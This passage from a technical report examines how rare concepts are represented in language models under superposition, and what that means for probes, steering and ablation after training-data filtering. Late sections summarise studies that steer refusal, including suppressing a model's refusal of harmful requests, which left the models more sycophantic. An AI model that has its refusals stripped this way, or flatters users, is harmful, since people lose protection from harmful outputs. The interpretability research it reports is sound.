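$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u)$$

where $\tau$ depends on the learning rate. The time needed to come within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the full strength is

$$t=\frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

The network learns a weak mode slowly because each layer's update is multiplied by the weights in the other layer, so both layers barely change while their weights are tiny. A network with a single layer of weights has no such delay, and all its modes reach half their final strength at about the same time.

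Suppose 100 items share four properties that no other item has, and a separate group of five items shares four properties of its own. The mode for the large group has strength $\sqrt{100\times 4}=20$, and the mode for the small group has strength $\sqrt{5\times 4}\approx 4.5$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the network learns the large group in $0.38\tau$ and the small one in $1.36\tau$, about 3.6 times as long. When the network has learned the large group, the small group's representation is at 6 per cent of its final strength.

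Longer training would complete the small group's mode, but that mode would still contribute less to the hidden activations overall than the large group's. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives an item's activity along a mode as $\sqrt{u}\,v_i$, where $v_i$ is the item's position on that mode and the squares of all the $v_i$ sum to one. The squared activity summed over all items is therefore $u$, which is 20 for the large group and 4.5 for the small one. But the small group's total comes from only five items, each with about twice the activity of an item in the large group, so a concept can account for little of the overall variation and still be easy to see when it is present.

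The outcome is different if the items stay the same but appear less often. If every item in a group becomes 20 times rarer, the right-hand side of the equation shrinks by a factor of 20, so learning takes 20 times as long but reaches the same final value $s$. Training longer or giving the rare examples more weight then removes the effect completely.

In this theory, the directions of different modes are perpendicular, so the network learns a rare concept later but doesn't make it overlap with others. But a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than there are modes keeps only the strongest modes, like the linear toy network in the previous section.

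Real networks are nonlinear. Saxe and colleagues trained a network with a nonlinear hidden layer on 32 items arranged in a family tree, and its learning curves were fairly close to those their formula predicted. They warned that the agreement probably depends on the task.

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) applies the theory to language by treating the modes of the same matrix of tokens and distinct contexts as the concepts that a model learns. A simplified model with a squared-error loss learns the strongest modes first. For invented sentences about organisms, the strongest mode separates animals from plants, and the next one helps to pick out mammals. Many modes have no obvious meaning alone, and the categories that people would recognise tend to be combinations of several modes. If toxicity is such a combination, a model might learn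 a crude version of it early and the finer distinctions much later, or not at all if training ends first.

### Learned equally well, represented unequally

A network may learn two features perfectly and still represent one much more strongly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute several independent features of an input, with a separate output for each. They then used linear regression to predict the activations from each feature's value and measured how much of the variance in the activations that feature explained.

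Lampinen and colleagues varied frequency using two easy features, which copied an input, and two hard ones, which indicated whether the sum of several inputs was odd. One feature of each type was present in 50 per cent of the examples and the other in 10 per cent. The network had 64 units in its last hidden layer for only four features, and each rare feature still occurred in over 3,000 training examples. Across 32 training runs, the networks computed all four features perfectly, but the rare ones explained less variance than the common ones of the same difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this is because common features receive more updates, so the network learns them earlier.

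Some of that gap follows from the measure itself. If a feature is present with probability $p$ and shifts the activations by a vector $d$, it contributes $p(1-p)\|d\|^2$ to the variance. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones. A common feature would therefore explain 2.8 times as much variance as a rare one even if both shifted the activations by the same amount, so lower variance alone doesn't show that the rare feature's shift is smaller.

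The comparison between easy and hard features avoids this problem because both were present half the time. The easy feature still explained far more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it, so learning order accounts for part of the difference. The variance that the easy feature explained kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one, so more training did not close the gap either.

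Learning order doesn't always decide which feature dominates. ResNets learned an object's colour before its shape, but represented shape more strongly in images of single objects. Fully trained networks slightly favoured the hard feature when training used the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training.

Steering still worked along a short direction, at least in these small networks. Lampinen and colleagues steered with the average difference in activations between inputs with and without a feature. They could flip the network's answer about either feature on every test input without changing its answer about the other, unless they pushed extremely far along the hard feature's direction. The hard feature needed a smaller push than the easy one. They didn't run this test on common and rare features.

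Low variance is a bigger obstacle for methods that search activations without labels. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions of greatest variance, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one. Beating chance on the hard feature required at least four directions. They expect a similar bias in sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into candidate features, because these are trained to reconstruct the activations and can reduce their error most by capturing the parts that vary most. A search without labels could therefore miss a rare concept that a probe trained on labelled examples would find.

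## How model width and correlations between concepts change the effect

The effect of crowding on a rare concept depends on the model's width (how many dimensions it has) and on which other concepts appear alongside it. A wide model can represent even rare concepts with directions that overlap little. Concepts that often occur together can overlap heavily without harm. Filtering the training data doesn't change the model's width, but it changes how often a concept appears and which concepts appear with it.

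### Keeping a few features or keeping them all

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) varied width and frequency together. They used nearly the same toy network as Elhage and colleagues, with up to 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. A feature's frequency was its probability of being active, which in most runs fell with the feature's rank as a power law, $p_i \propto 1/i^{\alpha}$. A higher $\alpha$ makes the frequencies more unequal.

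They controlled the amount of superposition with ordinary weight decay or a reversed version, which pulls every direction towards length one. They counted a feature as represented if its direction was longer than one half.

With ordinary weight decay, the network kept only the most frequent features, roughly as many as it had dimensions. This is called *weak superposition*. With weight decay reversed, it kept all the features and their directions overlapped, which is called *strong superposition*.

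A rare feature fares differently in the two regimes. Under weak superposition it disappears, and the loss comes almost entirely from the missing features:

$$L \approx \tfrac{4}{3}\sum_{i\ \text{missing}} p_i$$

Here $4/3$ is the average squared value of an active feature. Under strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps. If a space of $m$ dimensions holds many more than $m$ directions, some pair must have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ or more. Every overlap can stay down at that level for at most about $m^2/2$ directions.

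The trained networks divided this space unevenly among features. The most frequent features, up to about $m^2/2$ of them, had direction vectors slightly longer than 1 and squared overlaps that averaged about $1/m$. The rarer features had vectors slightly shorter than 1 and larger overlaps. In some networks, the mean squared overlap of these rarer features was around 1 and barely fell as width increased.

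Liu and colleagues propose that the network packs rare features into a small region, where they overlap heavily with one another but only slightly with common features. If so, a developer would confuse a rare concept with another rare concept more often than with a common one. Liu and colleagues admit that dividing features into just two groups, rare and common, is a simplification, and that a feature's space may shrink gradually as the feature becomes rarer.

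The effect of filtering depends heavily on the regime. As a rough example, suppose that frequency is inversely proportional to rank and the network has 64 dimensions. Filtering out 95 per cent of a concept's occurrences moves it from rank 50 to about rank 1,000. Under weak superposition the network keeps only about 64 features, so it loses the concept. Under strong superposition about 2,000 features can have small overlaps, and the concept is still among them. A concept that started at rank 200 would fall to rank 4,000, among the features with larger overlaps.

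Other training choices also affect superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a network packs into each neuron, and found that dropout lowers this number.

### Rare tokens in real language models

Liu and colleagues tested which regime language models are in by treating each token as a feature and examining the output vectors of four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with models from about 100 million to about 70 billion parameters. The vocabularies are far larger than the models are wide, yet every token had a vector of non-zero length, so they concluded that language models are in strong superposition. The mean squared overlap between vectors fell roughly as $1/m$, as in the toy networks.

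These results don't show how well the model represents rare tokens. Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$, and an average over all pairs can hide a small group of tokens whose vectors overlap heavily. If 500 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 all had the same direction, the mean squared overlap at width 1,024 would rise by only about 10 per cent, which would be hard to notice in data this noisy. A token's vector can also have a non-zero length without representing the token well. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training loss favours keeping a vector for an unimportant token so that the model can give it a low score.

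They did not compare common tokens with rare ones, and other measurements of length disagree. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, plotted vector length against token count for OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, after 20 billion tokens of training. Output vectors were longer for more frequent tokens, up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then shorter again for the most common tokens. The input vectors had barely changed in length since training began. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), however, cites earlier studies in which frequent tokens had much shorter embeddings than rare ones. The drop in output vector length among OLMo's most common tokens might explain part of the difference.

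There is even less evidence about crowding. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) reports that replacing a token with its nearest neighbour moves the embedding further when the token is rarer, which suggests that rarer tokens have more space around them. But doubling the length of two vectors while keeping the angle between them fixed also doubles the distance between them, so the result could reflect differences in length. None of these measurements shows whether rare tokens overlap more with other tokens, and a token is much narrower than a concept like toxicity.

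### What extra width does

If the toy results carry over, the same filter should do less harm in a wider model, because a concept would have to be much rarer to end up in the crowded group. At 1,024 dimensions, the typical overlap is about 0.03, and about 520,000 directions can fit with overlaps that small. At 8,192 dimensions, the typical overlap is 0.011, and the number of directions that can fit grows to about 34 million.

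That assumes the wider model doesn't also represent many more concepts, but it may well, since Gu and colleagues found that larger models learn facts from smaller shares of the data. Liu and colleagues observe that models between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly by adding layers, which adds no dimensions to the space where directions overlap.

Frequency probably still matters when the network is wide enough to represent every feature. Liu and colleagues trained more toy networks in which $m^2/2$ exceeded the number of features, and they think the common features still had smaller overlaps than the rare ones.

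A wider model's lower loss is weak evidence that it represents rare concepts better. Token frequencies in text follow a power law with $\alpha$ near 1, and Liu and colleagues expect that in this case most of the width-dependent loss comes from small overlaps among well-represented features. The average loss could therefore fall while a rare concept still overlaps heavily with others.

### Concepts that occur together

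All the toy features so far were active independently, or nearly so. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on correlated and anticorrelated features. In a correlated set, one random draw decided whether all the features were active or none were. In an anticorrelated set, only one feature could be active at a time.

With two correlated pairs in two dimensions, the network placed the members of each pair at right angles. With three pairs, that arrangement no longer fit, so the network placed the members of each pair side by side. It stored the members of anticorrelated pairs in opposite directions.

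The earlier calculation for two features in one dimension explains these preferences. When both features have a frequency of 0.05, the network can store them as opposites or merge them, in which case both readings are the average of the two values.

| How the two features occur | Cost as opposites | Cost when merged |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | 0.0167 |
| Independently | 0.0008 | 0.0160 |
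| Always together | 0.0167 | 0.0042 |

Features represented in opposite directions cancel when both are active, so this arrangement is a poor choice for concepts that always occur together. Merging the two concepts produces only a quarter as much loss, but the network can then no longer separate them.

In another experiment, with three correlated pairs of features in two dimensions, all six directions stayed distinct when the features' frequency was below about 0.05. One pair merged at frequencies between 0.05 and 0.15, and all three merged above about 0.25. Elhage and colleagues changed all six frequencies together, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a filter makes only one feature rarer.

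When a model has more dimensions, correlated features interfere little with one another. With two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were almost perpendicular, and the overlaps were mostly between features from different sets. If a language model arranged concepts this way, each concept would overlap mostly with concepts that seldom appear in the same text, so its average overlap would overstate the interference in typical text.

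Correlations in the data also largely determine which features overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the patterns of overlap in networks trained on the same kind of data. Each set of ten networks had between 6 and 90 classes and a third as many dimensions. The correlation between the networks' patterns was about 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated and between 0.80 and 0.92 when all the inputs were correlated.

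*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compares the cosine similarities among the vectors for 20,000 tokens in different language models. Most models in the same family had similar patterns despite different widths, although for the Llama 3 models this held only for the output vectors. So a wider model may have smaller overlaps between tokens' vectors while each token keeps much the same neighbours.

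### When overlap carries information

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied features whose correlations came from real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a set of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". Each training example recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, so a word's frequency was the share of blocks that contained it. They trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues to compress and reconstruct these records.

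The network's reading of word $i$ again combines the word's own signal, $\|w_i\|^2 f_i$, with interference from the other words, where $f_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if not. If the other words tend to appear with word $i$, their interference raises the reading when word $i$ is present and the reading should be high. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

In a network without the ReLU, this can work perfectly. If the data vary along no more than $m$ directions, and each feature is measured from its average, the interference equals $(1-\|w_i\|^2)f_i$. A word whose direction has a squared length of 0.3 then gets 30 per cent of its reading from its own direction and 70 per cent from its neighbours, and the reading is exact even though the direction is short and overlaps with many others.

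Prieto and colleagues use this to divide superposition into two kinds. In both, a feature's direction overlaps with at least one other, but some decoder can still recover the feature accurately. A linear decoder is enough for *linear superposition*, while *non-linear superposition* requires a non-linear step, such as a ReLU that removes false readings. The months of the year were in linear superposition. No two of their directions were perpendicular, but a linear decoder recovered 98 per cent of the variance. The directions formed a circle because neighbouring months tend to appear together. Some researchers cite such circles as evidence against the strong linear representation hypothesis, but Prieto and colleagues argue that they can arise from ordinary features with one direction each.

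In a network with 800 dimensions, with the threshold set at half the variance, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,400 or so words presumably missed the threshold with both kinds of decoder.

Frequency clearly matters here, but part of the effect comes from measuring the share of a word's variance that a decoder recovers. A word that appears in a fifth of the blocks has a variance of 0.16, and one that appears in a hundredth has about 0.01. If interference adds an average squared error of 0.005 to both, the decoder recovers 97 per cent of the variance for the common word and 49 per cent for the rare one. The rare word therefore misses the threshold even though both words have the same amount of interference.

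A linear probe may still detect a word stored in non-linear superposition. The network recovers the word with a dot product, a bias and a ReLU, and a linear probe does much the same when it compares a dot product with a cut-off.

Width and weight decay affect how much concepts share directions. At a width where the months already had separate directions, the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still overlapped in an ordered pattern. Words on related topics formed clear clusters in a network with 200 dimensions and weaker ones in a network with 800, but the clusters returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Separate directions for 10,000 words would need a total squared length, which weight decay penalizes, of about 10,000, whereas a purely linear arrangement in 800 dimensions needs only 800. Weight decay made the network drop rare features when the features were independent,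 but when features are correlated, the network can keep some trace of a rare word in directions it shares with related words.

The network's reading of such a word depends on the words that usually surround it. "Beatles" is too rare to have a dimension nearly to itself. The network recovered more than half of the word's variance in real text, but almost none when the word appeared alone. The surrounding words improved the reading in 81 per cent of the held-out examples that contained "Beatles". "Christmas", which is more common, had a reading of only 0.2 when it appeared alone and depended on words such as "December" for the rest. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, context helped in every example. A negative bias prevented false readings when the usual context appeared without these words, but it also weakened the reading when they appeared in unusual contexts.

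The network can also place rare words near related ones while representing the words themselves poorly. Words for which it recovered less than 30 per cent of the variance still clustered by topic. A developer therefore can't conclude that a model represents a filtered concept just because the concept's direction lies near those of related concepts. The direction might mostly represent the topic.

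The network is very simple, and its only task is to restore its input. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles with a second web corpus and in a two-layer transformer trained to predict which words had already appeared. They did not report the same test of frequent and rare words in a full language model.

### Two filters that leave the same count

High overlap between concepts can therefore help when a concept appears with the concepts it usually occurs with, and hurt when it appears without them. This matters for filtering because filtering the training data also changes which concepts usually occur together.

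Suppose a corpus has a million passages, and 10,000 of them contain an insult. A thousand passages are reports of hate-speech trials, and half of these quote an insult. One filter removes 95 per cent of the insulting passages at random. Another removes all of them except the trial reports, perhaps because it exempts news sites.

| | Random filter | Filter that spares trial reports |
|---|---|---|
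| Insulting passages left | 500 | 500 |
| Insulting passages that are trial reports | 25 | 500 |
| Trial reports without an insult | 500 | 500 |
| Correlation between insults and trial reports | 0.05 | 0.71 |

If the toy network has only one dimension to store "insult" and "trial report", with no biases and a value of 1 for each feature when it is present, the best arrangement after the random filter is to store them roughly as opposites. The network then recovers 475 of the 500 insults almost perfectly and misses the 25 in trial reports.

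After the other filter, features pointing in opposite directions would cancel each other out on every insult, so the best arrangement points both the same way, with a length of 0.53 for "insult" and 0.85 for "trial report". The reading for "insult" is then 0.72 in a trial report that quotes an insult, 0.45 in a trial report that doesn't, and only 0.28 for an insult anywhere else.

A cut-off of 0.6 would make no errors on held-out text from the filtered corpus, because that corpus has no insults outside trial reports. It would miss all insults in chats, and lowering it enough to catch them would also flag harmless trial reports. If training also sets the biases, the readings become about 0.89 for trial reports with insults, 0.11 for harmless trial reports and 0.21 for insults in chats. A cut-off between 0.11 and 0.21 would then work, but a developer who placed it midway between the two kinds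 of trial report would still miss insults in chats.

Using a single dimension exaggerates the problem, since a real model could keep a second direction that separates insults from trials. But the two filters leave the same number of insults, so the difference between them comes entirely from context. Real filters are more like the second. A list of blocked words misses insults that use ordinary vocabulary, and a list of blocked websites removes text on those sites' usual topics along with the abuse.

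Context is therefore a confound in experiments on frequency. When Li and colleagues added toxic forum text to their training data, they also introduced the forum's topics and style. To separate the effects of frequency and context, researchers could train one model on toxic documents from a single source and another on the same number from many sources, then compare how well probes and steering work in each.

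## What overlap between directions does to probes, steering and ablation

In toy networks, the directions of rare concepts tend to overlap more with those of other concepts. A probe can partly correct for this overlap. Steering along a concept's direction disturbs each overlapping concept in proportion to the overlap, and ablating the direction disturbs it in proportion to the overlap squared.

To derive these effects, add noise to the earlier formula for the activations:

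$$h = \sum_j x_j w_j + n$$

where every direction $w_j$ has length one, $x_j$ is 1 if concept $j$ is present and 0 if not, and $n$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 along any direction. The numbers calculated from this formula below are original to this report. They concern a concept $c$ and a single neighbour $j$, which is active half the time, and $\rho$ is the cosine similarity between their directions.

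### Probes

The simplest probe takes the dot product of $h$ with $w_c$, which gives $x_c + \rho x_j$ plus noise. This reading rises by 1 when the concept appears. The neighbour and the noise make it vary with a variance of $0.25\rho^2 + 0.04$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.25\rho^2 + 0.04}}$$

A better probe tilts away from the neighbour. If $S$ is the covariance matrix of everything in the activations except the concept, the best linear probe points along $S^{-1}w_c$, and its squared signal-to-noise ratio is $w_c^T S^{-1} w_c$. With one neighbour, this is about $25(1 - 0.86\rho^2)$. At an overlap of 0.8, the best probe points roughly along $w_c - 0.69w_j$, which removes most of the neighbour's false signal but also some of the concept's own signal.

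| Overlap | Ratio along $w_c$ | Ratio for best probe | Accuracy along $w_c$ | Accuracy of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.43 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 96% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 85% | 95% |

The accuracies assume that half the texts contain the concept and that the cut-off lies midway between the average readings for the two groups. Even a large overlap leaves the best probe quite accurate. A short direction is a bigger problem, because halving its length halves every ratio in the table. With the best probe, a concept whose direction is half the usual length and has an overlap of 0.1 has a ratio of 2.5, which is lower than the ratio for a full-length direction with an overlap of 0.8.

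The correction works only if the probe's training data includes examples where the concept and its neighbour occur separately. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, notes that a probe meant to find the target object's position could instead track the position of a red mug, if the mug was the target throughout the probe's training data. The paper therefore distinguishes ordinary decodability from "strong decodability", where the same probe still works, without retraining, on inputs altered to change the answer.

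### Many neighbours at once

A real concept has thousands of neighbours, and a probe can't be perpendicular to all of them. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) studied how many dimensions a model needs for probes to recover features despite this overlap. They separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. *Linear representation* is the assumption behind the formula for $h$. *Linear accessibility* means that each feature also has a probe vector $b_i$ whose dot product with the activations recovers that feature's value.

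A probe $b_i$ for feature $i$ picks up feature $j$ with strength $b_i \cdot w_j$, where $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. An accurate probe therefore has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of other features, but those directions can overlap with each other. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but both probes are exact because the "cat" probe is perpendicular to the "happy" direction and the "happy" probe is perpendicular to the "cat" direction. They also construct arrangements in which large groups of features have strongly correlated directions and linear probes still recover every feature.

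They then proved that if up to $k$ of $m$ features can be active at once, and linear probes must recover every feature for every possible combination, the number of dimensions has to grow roughly as $k^2 \log m$. A non-linear decoder needs only about $k \log(m/k)$. Adding a bias and an activation function to the linear probe doesn't help much.

Requiring a probe to work on every combination of active features is very strict. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) required only that it work with high probability on one given set. Vompa split the probe's error into noise and interference from other active features. If the directions are random, interference from different features partly cancels, and about $k \log m$ dimensions are enough.

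The difference is large at realistic sizes. Suppose there are 100,000 features, 20 are active at once, and readings may be off by up to 0.5. Without noise, Vompa's formula gives about 2,700 dimensions for a 99 per cent chance that all the readings on a given input are within that limit. Random directions need about 88,000 dimensions to overlap so little that no combination of 20 features could cause an error. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has 2,304 dimensions. Linear probes should therefore work for most features on most inputs, though some combinations of features cause errors.

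These averages may not apply to a rare concept. Vompa assumes directions are spread evenly, but Liu and colleagues suspect networks pack rare features into a small region. Vompa also calls the connection between his result and real language models speculative. If the connection holds, a model could store a concept in a form that its later layers can decode over several steps but a linear probe can't. A failed probe would then again be poor evidence that filtering had removed the concept.

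### Steering

Steering replaces $h$ with $h + a w_c$, where $a$ is the size of the push. This changes the reading along the neighbour's direction $w_j$ by $a\rho$. At an overlap of $\rho = 0.8$, a push of 2 changes the neighbour's reading by 1.6, which is more than the neighbour's presence would change it. At an overlap of 0.1, the change is 0.2. The change is the same for every input, whether or not either concept is present.

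A developer who knows about the neighbour can avoid it by pushing along $w_c - \rho w_j$, which is perpendicular to $w_j$. This push must be $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times as long to move the concept's reading by the same amount as a push along $w_c$, or 1.67 times as long at an overlap of 0.8. The longer push may disturb neighbours that the developer doesn't know about.

The effect of steering on the model's behaviour depends on how its later layers read the neighbour, and they don't have to read it along $w_j$. In the "cat" and "happy" example, a push along the "cat" direction doesn't change the output of the "happy" probe. If the later layers read "happy" the way that probe does, steering "cat" doesn't affect "happy", even though the two directions overlap.

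However, training does little to develop such a correction for a rare concept. Suppose the later layers read the neighbour $j$ with the best linear probe for the training data, and the overlap is 0.8. If concept $c$ was active on half the training inputs, the best probe for $j$ discounts it, and a push of 1 along $w_c$ moves the neighbour's reading by only 0.25. If $c$ was active on one input in 2,000, the probe barely discounts it, and the same push moves the reading by 0.80. Filtering could therefore make steering more disruptive even if it left every overlap unchanged. This prediction comes from a simple model and depends on the later layers being close to the best linear probe.

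Steering can also have side effects without any overlap, because most current language models rescale the activations to a fixed length before each layer processes them. Adding a perpendicular steering vector as long as the original activations shrinks everything else by 29 per cent after rescaling. A vector half as long shrinks it by 11 per cent.

### Ablation

If only the neighbour is present, ablation removes a component of size $\rho$, and the reading along $w_j$ falls from 1 to $1 - \rho^2$. The neighbour loses 64 per cent of its reading at an overlap of 0.8, 18 per cent at 0.43, and 1 per cent at 0.1. Small overlaps do much less harm here than in steering because the loss depends on the square of the overlap.

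The total loss across all neighbours is the sum of squared overlaps, which also appears in the capacity formula that Shi and colleagues use. For directions of length one, ablating a feature with a capacity of one half removes the equivalent of one whole feature from its neighbours, and ablating a feature with a capacity of one quarter removes the equivalent of three.

The neighbour is still detectable after ablation. At an overlap of 0.8 its signal falls to 36 per cent, but ablation also removes some of the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls only from 5 to 3 when $c$ is absent. A developer could train a new probe to use the weaker signal, but the model's later layers were trained on the full signal, and ablation doesn't change their weights.

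### Estimating the direction

These derivations assume that the developer knows $w_c$. In practice, most developers estimate it as the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the concept. The estimate also includes any other feature that is more common in one group. If 70 per cent of the toxic examples mention sport and 30 per cent of the harmless ones do, the estimated vector is $w_c + 0.4w_j$, where $w_j$ is the direction for sport. Steering with this vector also affects sport, even if $w_c$ and $w_j$ are perpendicular.

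In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested how errors of this kind relate to overlap. They generated artificial activations from a known concept direction and many interfering features, and varied the largest overlap between any two features and the number of features active at once. They measured how well the two groups of activations separated, using the squared distance between the group averages divided by the total variance within the groups. This separation had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched the true direction, and a correlation of −0.01 with the largest overlap.

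The experiment is a weak test of the argument that overlap weakens control, although its result seems to count against that argument. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured the largest overlap between any two features, which may both be unrelated to the steered concept. They also drew the interfering features in the same way for both groups, so the effect of interference mostly cancels when the groups are compared. Finally, they measured the accuracy of the estimated direction, but the side effects derived above occur even when the estimate is perfect.

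In real models, the correlation between separation and the effect of steering was 0.69 to 0.82 across six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, tested on 38 multiple-choice datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. This may partly come from how the two are measured, since a longer difference vector increases the separation score and also gives a bigger push at the same steering setting. But a second measure, which ignores length and records how consistently pairs of examples differ in the same direction, correlated with the effect of steering nearly as well, at 0.63 to 0.82.

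Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also found, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets, that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples separated well along the steering direction. Braun built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. These vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one tended to be hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

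Both studies suggest that a concept that separates poorly after filtering would also be harder to steer. But neither varied how often a concept occurred in training, and both measured steering by how far the model's answers moved, without penalizing any loss of general ability.

### Why a good probe may not give a good steering vector

A probe can detect a concept along any direction in which the activations vary with it, but steering works only along a direction that the later layers use. If the model's answer depends on the activations through a vector $r$, pushing the activations by $a$ along $w_c$ changes the answer by $a(r \cdot w_c)$. Steering therefore has no effect when $r$ and $w_c$ are perpendicular, even if the probe is accurate.

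When a model stores a concept in more than one place, a probe can detect the concept along a direction that doesn't affect the output. Suppose the concept appears along two perpendicular directions of equal length, and the later layers use only one of them. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, a probe on the unused direction is over 99 per cent accurate, but a push along that direction has no effect on the output. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept includes both directions, so a push along it has about 30 per cent less effect than an equal push along the direction the later layers use.

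In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) looked for this gap with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. Billa compared its accuracy with that of a small non-linear network trained to correct the activations before that step. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", this network found the right next item for over 90 per cent of prompts at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, while the logit lens found none before layer 18. Steering had no useful effect at layer 13 and worked well at layer 24.

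Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts, the logit lens's highest accuracy across layers predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. It predicted the steering effect for a given disturbance to unrelated prompts less well, with correlations of about 0.64.

Billa sorts concepts into three regimes. If even the non-linear network can't detect a concept, it isn't in the activations yet and no steering method can work. If the network detects it but the logit lens doesn't, the concept is present but simple steering fails. If both detect it, simple steering works. In terms of filtering, these regimes correspond loosely to a concept the model hasn't learned, one that the tools can't use, and one that a developer can control.

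The middle regime is harder to interpret than the scheme suggests. Billa describes the concepts in this regime as non-linearly encoded, but the logit lens tests only whether a concept lines up with the output tokens. A concept could be linearly encoded along a direction that the output step doesn't read. A flexible network used as a probe might also learn that Thursday follows Wednesday, even if the activations contain only the word "Wednesday".

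The rule that steering needs alignment with the output has clear exceptions. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as giving the opposite of a word. Some of these vectors produced the right behaviour more than 90 per cent of the time, even though the logit lens turned them into meaningless lists of tokens. According to the paper, the vectors carry an instruction for later layers, and the answer appears only after those layers have acted on it.

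Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how such indirect effects arise in steering refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. In a transformer, attention scores determine which earlier tokens to draw information from, and attention values determine what information to copy. Cheng and colleagues steered three models while holding different parts at their unsteered settings. Freezing all the attention scores reduced the effect of steering by only 9 per cent on average, while freezing the values reduced it by 64 per cent. Blocking the steering vector's direct effect on the MLPs, the other main component of each layer, reduced it by 45 per cent.

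One refusal vector for Gemma 2 2B was uninterpretable under the logit lens, but passing it through the value step of individual attention components gave results related to words such as "forbidding" and "never". The logit lens misses this path through attention because it skips every layer between the steered layer and the output.

Cheng and colleagues also found that cosine similarity can understate how much two vectors have in common. They built refusal vectors by three methods, and the cosine similarities between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42 in the two models where they made the comparison. But the vectors acted through nearly the same connections, and the connections found for one vector reproduced most of the effect of another. Each vector also kept most of its effect when they set between 85 and 96 per cent of its entries to zero. The later layers therefore seem to respond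 to a small part of each vector, so the cosine similarity between two whole vectors is a rough guide to whether steering with one will disturb the other. All of this evidence concerns refusal, which is unusually easy to steer.

A developer can sometimes detect a problem but be unable to fix it by steering. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that linear probes on language models' activations could detect errors on medical questions. The probe's confidence on an individual question did not correlate with the effect of steering on it ($r = -0.002$). By the paper's estimate, 88 per cent of the difference between the contrasting examples was shared with computation the model needed for the task, and erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The probe could still be used to decide when the model should abstain from answering.

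### Side effects of steering well-represented concepts

If crowding were the only cause of side effects, developers could steer well-represented concepts without disturbing much else. Refusal is a good test of this, since simple steering changes it easily and Billa reports a separability of 0.988 for it at the middle layer of a small Llama model.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They tried to suppress refusal, reduce bias or reduce hallucination (false or unsupported claims), and tested the steered models on 18 datasets. Suppressing refusal worked best, but it also changed nearly everything else they measured, most consistently by making the models more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations. It severely damaged Llama's performance on commonsense moral questions but hardly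 damaged Qwen's.

They call such side effects "entanglement", which they define as the root-mean-square change in a model's scores on every kind of behaviour other than the one steered. Li and colleagues use the same word for overlap between directions. Directions may overlap without any change in behaviour if later layers correct for the overlap. Behaviours may also change together without overlapping directions, either because one depends on the other or because the examples used to build the vector included both. For example, a model that has become more willing to comply with harmful requests might flatter users for the same reason.

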